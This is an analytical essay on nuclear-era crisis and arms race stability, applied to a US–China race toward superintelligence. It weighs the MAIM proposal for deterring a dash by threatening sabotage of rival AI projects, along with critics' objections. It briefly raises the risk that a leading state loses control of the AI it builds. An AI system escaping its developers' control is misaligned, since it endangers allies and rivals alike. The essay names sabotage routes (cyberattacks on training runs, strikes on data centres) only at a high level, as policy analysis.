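# Crisis Stability and Arms Race Stability in the Approach to Superintelligent AI

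## The Cold War distinction between crisis stability and arms race stability

Crisis stability and arms race stability are concepts from nuclear strategy. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even in a tense confrontation. Arms race stability means that neither side feels driven to build up its arsenal faster than it otherwise would. American strategists worked out the reasoning behind both in the 1950s and 1960s, and US and Soviet negotiators later relied on it for the 1972 arms agreements, which capped missile defences and long-range missiles.

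Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied both concepts to the contest, chiefly between the United States and China, to build AI systems that match and then exceed human abilities. A government that sees its rival close to a breakthrough may want to attack the rival's AI projects before they succeed, and over a longer period each country may push the other to develop the technology faster than either thinks safe. A measure that reduces one of these dangers can make the other worse, as Cold War strategists found with missiles.

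"Strategic stability", the umbrella term for both concepts, has never had a settled meaning. Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START nuclear talks with Russia, counted three senses. The narrow one means that states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to enlarge their arsenals. A broader one means that nuclear powers are not fighting each other at all, and the broadest describes any international situation unlikely to produce a war. American officials mostly use the narrow sense, while Russian officials use all three. Chinese officials have at times refused to apply the term to their own country, arguing that stability requires at least a nuclear balance. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on the history of the idea, quotes the nuclear policy analyst James Acton's remark that its proponents have never agreed on one definition.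 The essay also reports that analysts increasingly apply the stability test to AI. The narrow sense is the useful one for that purpose, since the other two are nearly synonyms for peace.

Acton views crisis instability and arms race instability as the same problem on different timescales. In both cases, a state fears that its opponent could gain by using nuclear weapons first. Within minutes or days, the state may launch its weapons or put its forces on alert. Over months it can move weapons to safer or more threatening places, and over years it can build more.

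### The first-strike threshold

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two countries that both prefer peace could still reason their way into a war. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

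For missiles, the question comes down to a comparison of costs. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, set the cost of striking first against the potential cost of waiting and risking an enemy strike. The simplest version of that comparison needs three numbers. Let *a* be the cost to a country of a war that it starts itself, *b* the cost of a war that its rival starts, and *p* the chance, in the country's own estimate, that the rival will strike if it waits. Count continued peace as costing nothing. Striking then costs *a* for certain, and waiting costs *p* × *b* on average. The country does better to strike when

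*p* × *b* > *a*, that is, when *p* > *a*/*b*.

If *a* is 60 and *b* is 100, the threshold is 0.6. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50 percent will wait, and one that puts it at 70 percent will strike, even though it would have much preferred peace. The gap between 60 and 100 exists because a surprise attack destroys many of the rival's weapons on the ground, which weakens the reply.

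If both countries protect their weapons so well that a surprise attack would destroy few of them, the country that strikes first still suffers nearly the full retaliation. This raises *a* to, say, 95 and the threshold to 0.95, so a government would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking first made sense. The countries are as hostile as before and no less able to destroy each other.

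A protected force gives a state what strategists call a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. Schelling argued that if the enemy moves first, 200 bombers that are safe from attack are worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Equal numbers of weapons are therefore weak evidence of stability. He compared a balance between equal but vulnerable forces to a gunfight in the Old West, where either man could kill the other but both would not necessarily die, so the faster draw had the advantage.

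Nobody in the 1950s could take such forces for granted. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which Schelling acknowledged as a strong influence, attacked the common belief that the mere existence of thermonuclear weapons made aggression irrational. Wohlstetter thought the balance was precarious and that deterrence took sustained effort and hard choices. The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961) reported an example from Morton Halperin, Schelling's collaborator, of what happens without that effort. If an accident occurs, country A must act as if it did not know it was an accident, even if it does, because country B will probably assume that A is preparing to retaliate and will therefore attack. Halperin's remedy was for both sides to have forces that could survive an attack and so would not need to react quickly. He thought this was probably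 safer than total disarmament.

Schelling found that, for two calculating players, fear does not multiply as the burglar story suggests, with each round of "he thinks I think he will shoot" adding to the danger. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, falling victim to one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack zero. He then gave each player a known chance of attacking without good reason, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20 percent for both, holding back is worth 0.64 to each and attacking 0.4, so both hold back, and further reasoning about each other's fears does not change the result. If it is 80 percent for both, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. In general, mutual fear adds nothing to the chance of war until the chance of an attack without good reason exceeds one minus the value of a successful surprise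 attack, which is 0.5 in this example, at which point both players are certain to attack.

If its rival is more likely to attack without reason, a country may be better off if it *cannot* launch a surprise attack, because the rival then has no need to strike first in self-defense. Schelling concluded that a country in this position should pay to improve its enemy's warning system if the enemy cannot afford to. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on the firm's vault, where one should buy the other a padlock if necessary.

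The spiral of fear returns once warning systems can err. A radar operator may miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and rules that make the first mistake rarer make the second more common. A government that grows more afraid of attack will sensibly loosen its rules for launching, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival sees this and does the same. Schelling showed that this process settles only if the product of the two sides' reaction slopes is less than one, where a side's slope is the amount its chance of mistaken attack rises for each unit of rise in the other's.

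The outcome depends heavily on the slope, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each side has a 5 percent chance of attacking by mistake even when the other poses no danger, and each adds half of the chance it sees on the other side. Both settle at 10 percent. If each adds 0.9 of that chance instead, both settle at 50 percent. At 0.92 they settle at about 63 percent, and a government with the 0.6 threshold above has reason to strike deliberately. Both countries would prefer to be less easily alarmed, and Schelling noted that two equally trustworthy rivals, if they had to have identical systems, would do best to agree to have no warning systems. He also saw that such an agreement is hard to enforce, because how long a government would wait to be sure depends on its future decisions, which inspectors cannot observe.

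Not every strategist wanted as much crisis stability as possible. The United States had promised to defend distant allies, including West Berlin, against larger Soviet armies, and that promise was hard to believe if neither superpower could ever rationally start a nuclear war. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* emphasizes a memo that Schelling himself sent to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, which recommended that any use of nuclear weapons be aimed at raising the shared risk of general war until the Soviets gave way. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* in 1991 that leaders are cautious partly because they know events can escape their control, so removing that risk might make it safer for states to bully others and fight small wars.

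### How build-ups settle or run away

The slower danger begins with the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but the large navy that Britain needed before the First World War to protect its shipping lanes could also seize any rival's colonies and trade. British ministers saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at them and tended to overlook how their own fleet looked to Germany.

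A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, illustrates the problem. The author considers whether Britain should build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If both Britain and Russia build, Britain will have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia builds, Britain will be much worse off. The author concludes that Britain should build but, as Jervis observes, never mentions the possibility that neither country builds.

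Jervis separates two questions that people conflate when they say that the attacker has the advantage. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether it is better to strike with existing forces or to wait. The answer to the first mostly governs arms races, and the answer to the second governs what he calls short-run stability. The two answers often go together, but they don't have to.

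Suppose defence is cheap, so that a country can offset each dollar its rival spends on arms with 50 cents. If one country spends 100 million dollars, the other responds with 50 million, the first with 25 million, and so on, and their combined spending never passes 200 million. If offsetting each dollar instead takes 1.20 dollars, the successive amounts are 100, 120, 144 and 173 million, and they keep growing until one country runs out of money.

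Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician who had made his name in weather forecasting, wrote the same idea as two equations. Let *x* and *y* be the arms levels of two countries. Then

change in *x* per year = *k*·*y* − *m*·*x* + *g*

change in *y* per year = *j*·*x* − *n*·*y* + *h*

The reaction coefficients *k* and *j* measure how much each country adds to its arms for every unit it sees on the other side. The restraint coefficients *m* and *n* measure how much a country's own arms level slows its buildup through expense and public weariness. The constants *g* and *h* represent motives to arm that would remain even if the other side had no arms, such as old grievances or ambitions. A negative value of *g* or *h* represents goodwill.

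The build-up settles when *m* × *n* is greater than *k* × *j*, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. If *y* is fixed, *x* settles at a level that rises by *k*/*m* for each unit of *y*, and *y* likewise rises by *j*/*n* for each unit of *x*. The condition is that the product of these two slopes is below one, which is the rule that Schelling reached for nervous warning systems. A crisis can therefore escalate out of control within hours for the same mathematical reason that an arms race can over decades.

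In this example, two identical countries each start at 20 units and face a constant push of 10. In the stable case, the reaction coefficient is 0.2 and the restraint coefficient is 0.4, so the restraint product (0.16) exceeds the reaction product (0.04). The runaway case swaps the two coefficients. The table shows each country's level when both adjust once a year.

| Year | Stable case | Runaway case |
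|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 26 | 34 |
| 2 | 31 | 51 |
| 3 | 35 | 71 |
| 5 | 40 | 124 |
| 10 | 47 | 383 |

The stable pair's arms level off at 50 units. The two cases are hard to tell apart in the first two years because arms rise quickly in both. The grievance terms do not appear in the stability condition. In the stable case, reconciliation lowers the level at which arms settle. In the runaway case, milder grievances only slow the increase, and only goodwill strong enough to make the grievance constants negative can reverse it.

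The countries in Richardson's equations react automatically and never look ahead, which is the main reason to treat the equations as a way of thinking rather than a forecast. Scholars still disagree about whether arms races tend to end in war. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that many past races were wasteful and dangerous, but that building up can be the right choice for a state that only wants security, for instance when it faces a rising adversary or when a new technology makes its existing weapons obsolete. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* disputes another common assumption, that states become steadily worse off as attack becomes easier. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defense has a strong advantage, but it falls and then partly recovers as the offensive advantage grows.

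### Weapons that pull the two apart

Crisis stability and arms race stability are separate concepts because restraining an arms race does not always make a crisis safer. Schelling showed this with arithmetic on missile numbers. In his example, a country must have 100 missiles left after an attack in order to deter one, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country owns 200 missiles, the enemy needs slightly more than 200 to bring it below the safe number. If it owns 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. A larger force on both sides makes a disarming strike harder and cheating on a treaty less rewarding. In this case the build-up strengthens crisis stability, and a treaty that cut both sides to low numbers would weaken it. Schelling warned that the example was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races, and he concluded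 that each case needs its own analysis.

Schelling's favourite reassuring weapon was the missile submarine. A country has no need to fire early from a submarine that the enemy cannot find, and the submarine missiles of the period were suited to hitting cities, which made them of little use for a disarming strike. He even suggested that the United States should not want to be the only country with such submarines, because a Soviet Union confident that it could retaliate would have less reason to strike first. The US Navy also argued that submarines would save money, because a few missiles at sea could deter as well as a much larger number on land. On these arguments, submarines improve both crisis stability and arms race stability. However, the search for ways to detect them can feed an arms race. Each navy has to do this research, if only to learn how to hide its own submarines, and every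 advance gives the other side a reason to build more or quieter ones. Schelling thought that the United States should search hard for a way to detect submarines but hope that none existed.

Putting multiple warheads on each missile weakened crisis stability by increasing the advantage of striking first. If each side has 400 single-warhead missiles, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying a missile in its silo, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 200 missiles and has none left, while the victim has 200. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker can aim two at every silo using only 80 missiles. It destroys about 300 missiles and keeps 320, while the victim has 100. Jervis judged that multiple warheads, together with vulnerable command centres, made a first strike almost surely advantageous if one counts only surviving weapons. He added that this count matters a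 great deal to leaders who believe that the side with more warheads left has won something, but little to those who expect all-out war to ruin both countries anyway. The effect on the arms race is less clear. Cheap extra warheads force a rival to protect its silos or build more, but they also make it nearly hopeless to compete by building missile defences, which removes one expensive form of competition.

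Those defences can favour striking first, even though an interceptor kills nobody. Suppose a country has 200 perfect interceptors around its cities and its rival has 1,000 warheads. If the rival attacks first, 800 get through. If the country attacks first and leaves the rival with 150, none do. The shield is nearly useless except to an aggressor, and in the terms used above it lowers *a*. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that nationwide missile defences on either side would generally erode first-strike stability. Defences were also bad for arms race stability. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir of his years as an Air Force planner, Kent recounts a study he led of every available means of limiting damage from a Soviet attack. Its main conclusion was that the Soviets could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, for less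 money.

Schelling pointed out that a defence with even odds of saving Chicago is a discouraging prospect, but interceptors around missile silos may deter an attack if they save a good part of the retaliatory force. The rival would then face more retaliation if it struck first. Such a defence may still feed the arms race, because a cautious rival will add missiles in case the interceptors are one day used to cover cities. The same system can therefore help crisis stability and harm arms race stability, and much depends on how well the rival can tell what it is for.

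### Preemption and prevention

A state launches a preemptive attack when it strikes first because it thinks the other side is about to strike, like a householder who shoots a burglar as the burglar raises his gun. It launches a preventive attack because it expects the other side to be much stronger later, whether or not that side plans to attack now. An example is a king who invades a peaceful neighbour because its population is growing faster than his own.

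The Cold War theory of crisis stability was about preemption. In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling and Halperin wrote that the most mischievous feature of modern strategic weapons was that they might greatly favour whichever side started the war. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, similarly summed up the literature of the day, in which the danger came from "soft" first-strike weapons that were powerful but exposed, and so tempted the other side to attack preemptively.

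Jervis thought this focus too narrow. The standard formula, he wrote, compares striking first with striking second and leaves out how a state rates its prospects if no war comes. The omission is easy to repair in the threshold model. Let *c* be the cost of continued peace, which is zero for a contented country and high for one that expects to decline. Waiting now costs *b* with probability *p* and *c* otherwise, and the threshold becomes

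(*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*).

With *a* at 60 and *b* at 100, a contented country strikes when *p* passes 0.6, as before. A country that puts *c* at 40 strikes when *p* passes one third. If *c* reaches 60, the threshold is zero, and the country has reason to attack even a rival it knows to be peaceful. A country strikes preemptively because *p* is high and preventively because *c* is high. Secure retaliatory forces discourage both kinds of attack by raising *a*. With *a* at 95, the threshold is 0.875 even when *c* is 60.

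The historical record supports Jervis's emphasis. He judged that aggression and long spirals of hostility have caused more wars than crisis instability has. He found it hard to name a single war that was inadvertent in the strict sense, meaning that both sides would have gone back to the previous peace immediately after the fighting began. The outbreak of war in 1914 is the usual example of mutual fear at work, but historians fiercely dispute that interpretation. Bismarck compared preventive war to committing suicide from fear of death, though he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

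### From missiles to AI

In a contest over AI, a "strike" is any attack that aims to destroy, disable or delay a rival's AI project. Examples include a cyberattack that corrupts a training run (the long computation that produces a new model), sabotage of a power supply, and a missile attack on a data centre. A "build-up" is the accumulation of whatever makes a country's AI stronger, including advanced chips, data centres, electricity, skilled researchers and, increasingly, AI systems that do AI research.

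The prospect of far more capable AI drives the build-up. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff's profile is how fast it goes, whether progress comes in jumps, and how evenly progress spreads across fields. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff, or part of one, in which progress speeds up further progress because AI does the work of improving AI. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals. Superintelligence might not give any state a decisive advantage, for instance if several countries reached it within weeks of each other.

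Richardson's terms carry over to AI fairly well. The reaction coefficient is a government's or a company's tendency to speed up when its rival does. The constant push is much larger than it was for missiles, because firms would build AI for profit and for science even without a rival abroad. The restraint coefficient may be smaller, because revenue from one data centre can fund the next, whereas missiles earn nothing. If so, the AI build-up is closer to the runaway condition than the nuclear one was, although competition between firms makes it hard to say how much of the speed is due to foreign rivals.

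The first-strike model applies less well to AI. A preemptive nuclear strike makes sense because it destroys weapons the enemy is about to use. A cyberattack on a rival's training run leaves the rival's hackers, missiles and nuclear forces intact, so a government that fears sabotage of its own data centres gains little by sabotaging the other side's first. The parameter *a* also includes the damage from whatever the victim does in reply with those forces, up to nuclear retaliation, unless a future AI could defeat that retaliation. The reciprocal fear of surprise attack would return in something like its old form if AI systems became the main means of attack as well as the main target.

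Most current writing on AI that uses the phrase "crisis stability" is about preventive attack. A state thinks its rival is months away from superintelligence, expects to be at that rival's mercy afterwards, and considers attacking while it still can. In the model, *p* may be close to zero and *c* enormous. Some Cold War remedies would ease the fear behind such an attack more than others. President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal of 1955 would have let each superpower photograph the other from the air to check that it was not preparing an attack. Comparable inspections of data centres could show a worried government that its rival has no plans to strike, but they might also show that the rival is about to reach superintelligence.

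## The case for deterring a dash to superintelligence by threat of sabotage

One proposal would use that worried government's temptation to attack to keep the peace. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it reach superintelligence first, and that if both sides expected this, neither would try to get there first. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a secure second strike.

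The three authors reserve the threat of sabotage for a dash, meaning one state's bid to turn a lead in AI into dominance over everyone else. They do not ask anyone to stop building AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND critique from early 2026, describes the other two parts of their strategy: keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from spreading, and staying competitive so that no other country gets to superintelligence first.

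### Why a rival would not sit still

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the case for deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including some that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Promises of good behaviour would not help. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance that the technology was for peaceful use. Other states would have reason to fear the project even if the leading state meant no harm, because it might lose control of what it built, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

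MAIM's proponents worry most about what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research and development runs with full autonomy rather than with AI assisting people. This drives an intelligence explosion. A three-month lead matters little while both countries advance at the same pace, but if the leader's research starts to run ten times as fast, three months' head start becomes worth thirty months of progress at the old pace. Defenders of MAIM made the same point in replies posted under *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), a sceptical essay by two policy analysts, Wildeford and Delaney. They wrote that the danger is the gap between countries, not the absolute level of anyone's AI, and they counted stealing a rival's model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

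Hendrycks and Khoja also think states could act on these fears. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. Most labs have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an escalation ladder that starts with covert sabotage and moves to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally hostilities that threaten targets unconnected with AI. Escalating slowly gives the other side a chance to back down at each step and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a severe one.

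If both governments expect sabotage to wreck any bid for dominance, neither has a reason to attempt one or to hurry in case the other gets there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see this as the main attraction of deterrence. A racing state tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up, whereas mutual deterrence slows both.

The TIME op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicted that MAIM would become the default as governments recognised the stakes. Its three authors do not think this default would be safe if left alone. Hendrycks and Khoja list measures to stabilise it. They say states should make their escalation ladders known, tie the sabotage of AI to concrete national security interests, and hold talks among several countries to clarify red lines, the thresholds whose crossing would bring a response, and to revise them as the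 technology changes. States should also accept transparency and verification measures, such as data centre inspections and chip location checks, and refrain from hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable versions need verification and enforcement.

### A threat to act before the event

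Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before the event it fears, rather than to retaliate after an attack as it would under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In Cold War terms, the attack would be preventive rather than preemptive, and *Superintelligence Strategy* used the phrase "preventive sabotage". The comparison also leaves out that Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, while both leading AI powers have them.

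The change in timing answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. An attack was an unmistakable red line, the victim could see it coming, and the victim would know who had sent it. The means of retaliation would survive and would very probably succeed. The weapons did not launch themselves, and both sides understood all of this. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that each of these features is either absent or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics who use such lists are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and a government may fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it.

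That answer works for the survival of forces and for attribution, but not for red lines, visibility and shared understanding. Those three matter more when the threat is to act early, because a research programme is harder to notice than a missile launch. The defenders who replied under Wildeford and Delaney's essay conceded that limited visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would succeed make MAIM less stable than MAD.

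Mazarr objects to the whole design of MAIM. He argues that the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM institutionalizes such strikes.

A formal model helps to explain why anyone would want to turn the logic round. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) asks how large a prize would have to be before a nuclear first strike paid. Let *π* be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the cost of nuclear war if it does not, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. The prize must exceed

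(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 120. If the enemy's forces are secure enough to reduce that chance to 10%, the prize must exceed 1,000.

The formula assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting, because a state that can retaliate survives if it waits. In the model, a state that comes second in a race to AGI has no such safety. If the leader controls its AI, it dominates the follower completely, and if the leader loses control, the follower is ruined too. Including this risk in the formula means subtracting the expected loss due to waiting from the numerator. If that loss is 60 and a dash has an even chance of success, the threshold falls from 120 to zero, and a frightened government has reason to dash for almost any prize. MAIM therefore has to lower the chance that a dash succeeds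 and also persuade each government that its rival's dash would fail, so that holding back is tolerable again.

### How likely is it?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written some months after his essay with Wildeford, breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a probability. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur, though the roles could be reversed. He adds that Russia might have even more reason to sabotage, since it cannot otherwise compete.

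The first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney defines this loss as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. He gives the premise about a 70 percent chance of being true. China will watch American progress closely, and a takeoff lasting months or years would give it time to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to disarm a nuclear power. Some Western scholars are also doubtful. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) cites MAIM as an example of the hype about what AI will do to deterrence.

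The second premise is that if China expects this, it will take action that sets American AI back by at least six months. Delaney puts the probability at about 60 percent. Governments go to extraordinary lengths to preserve their sovereignty, and the United States probably could not make a promise beforehand that would still bind it once it was dominant. But China would fear escalation and might prefer to copy American advances and stay close behind.

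The third premise, also given a probability of about 60 percent, is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange. But hawks could portray any settlement as surrender, and American officials might think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action.

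The three probabilities multiply to about 25 percent. Delaney justifies multiplying them by treating the premises as largely independent, but he doesn't need that assumption because each probability is already conditional on the earlier premises holding. The same numbers give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
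| China expects it, but takes no effective action | 28% |
| China acts, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China acts, and the United States backs down | 25% |

On these figures, sabotage leads to restraint in three out of five cases. Some of the failures would be no worse than an American project continuing at better-protected sites, but others would be wars. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and the total is sensitive to them: lowering all three by ten percentage points gives 15 percent, and raising them by ten gives 39 percent. The 25 percent also refers only to a delay of six months or more. Delaney separately considers whether the arrangement could last for the years or decades that careful development might take, and he thinks this depends on verification.

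Delaney separates this prediction, which he calls descriptive MAIM, from the normative claim that a MAIM regime is the safest path and that people should work to bring it about. *Superintelligence Strategy* defended both claims, but a person could accept either one and reject the other.

To judge the recommendation, Delaney compares three futures: sabotage escalates into nuclear war, the two countries negotiate a long joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States reaches superintelligence alone. A reader who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some strikes to get one, but a reader most worried about nuclear winter would not. People also disagree about how good a future shared with China would be compared with one the United States dominates. Because of these disagreements, supporters of MAIM would leave AI projects somewhat exposed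 to sabotage, while supporters of an American lead would protect them and promise severe retaliation.

### Where to draw the line

The critics agree most on the lack of a threshold for attack. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, writing for RAND in 2025, argued that there is no obvious point at which to launch one. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because if the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, no single step justifies a war.

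Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. Both its capability and its will to carry out the threat must be credible. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the other side must be responsive to such incentives. He finds that MAIM fails most on the three conditions about the red line. Fully automated AI research, the line that Hendrycks has suggested, is the latest point at which a state could possibly react. An earlier line, drawn at the capabilities that make such automation possible, is hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial work, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. A foreign government has to judge these capabilities from a distance, when even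 developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be and often find ways to improve a model after training it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion *is* a usable line and that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" also constrain behaviour without defining the word. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that some threats are too vague to be informative, such as a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI".

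The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because everyone would know if the power grid had gone down. Delaney offers a closer comparison with NATO, which has never specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down. Russia would probably intrude more if it were sure of going unpunished. But a country keeps each advance in AI, whereas an intruding plane goes home. Ambiguity may discourage a sudden leap, but it may not discourage a series of small steps. Some of those steps may already be under way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the self-reinforcing process that an intelligence explosion requires.

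Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, but a line there would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the transparency built up under MAIM could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins.

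States would still need a way to get this transparency. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular because a state cannot make a believable threat about a line it cannot monitor, and it cannot monitor the line until the threat has worked. The state could instead threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, but he describes this as unprecedented and close to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a gentler approach that starts with espionage, which intelligence agencies already conduct against rival AI projects, and could develop into inspections once states have a strong enough reason to accept them. This works only if espionage reveals enough to support the first threats. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, gives grounds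 to doubt that it would.

### The hair-trigger objection

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr thought the missing threshold would weaken the threat and, worse, lead each side to study the other's AI programme with near-paranoid intensity and probably misread it. They warned that the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The threshold model shows how this could happen. When a government sees almost no chance of being attacked, it compares only the cost of striking, *a*, with the cost of continued peace, *c*. Suppose *a* is 30, mostly because the victim would retaliate. If *c* is 10 during ordinary competition and jumps to 80 on the day a rival begins a recursion, the government has a strong reason to attack only from that day on, so the rival has good cause to stop short. Now suppose that *c* rises gradually and that governments misjudge it by up to 15 either way. An attack could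 then come at any point while the true value of *c* is between 15 and 45. The rival cannot tell where to stop, and a government may strike a programme that posed little danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to attack too early. They say this problem comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Escalation ladders and talks about red lines would give such a state options short of war.

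The reply is sound if governments would have the fear anyway, but Mazarr disputes that they would. After Hendrycks and Khoja's essay appeared, he repeated the hair-trigger warning and added that neither the American nor the Chinese government currently seems to think in these terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They think this complacency offers some protection against preventive war, though it is dangerous in other ways.

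Supporters of MAIM have to want that complacency to end. Deterrence cannot work on a government that does not fear its rival's project, and Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race to superintelligence among the policies that follow from favouring MAIM. In the model, this means raising *c*, which also makes a preventive attack attractive. If the fear will come anyway, it is better to have red lines and channels of communication ready. Otherwise, a campaign to spread it could create the crisis that MAIM is supposed to manage. Two of the three RAND critics have since turned to alternatives that rely on resilience, Mazarr in his own essay and Mueller in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026).

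### Whether the threat would deter

A threat of sabotage is believable only if the state making it is able and willing to carry it out. Mazarr doubts the ability, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja envision fewer, larger targets and more covert methods.

Wildeford and Delaney raise a harder problem about willingness: the target can deter the sabotage. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja cite essentially the same threat as proof that vague warnings work. If it does work, it discourages China from attacking American data centres as well as power stations, and MAIM does much less to deter the United States. Rendall and colleagues find it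 hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They add that a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Even a credible threat may not be enough to deter a dash. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observed that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. In the formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, this means that *D* is close to zero when a failed dash carries no further penalty. With *I* at 10 and a one-in-ten chance of success, the prize needed to justify a dash then drops from 1,000 to 100.

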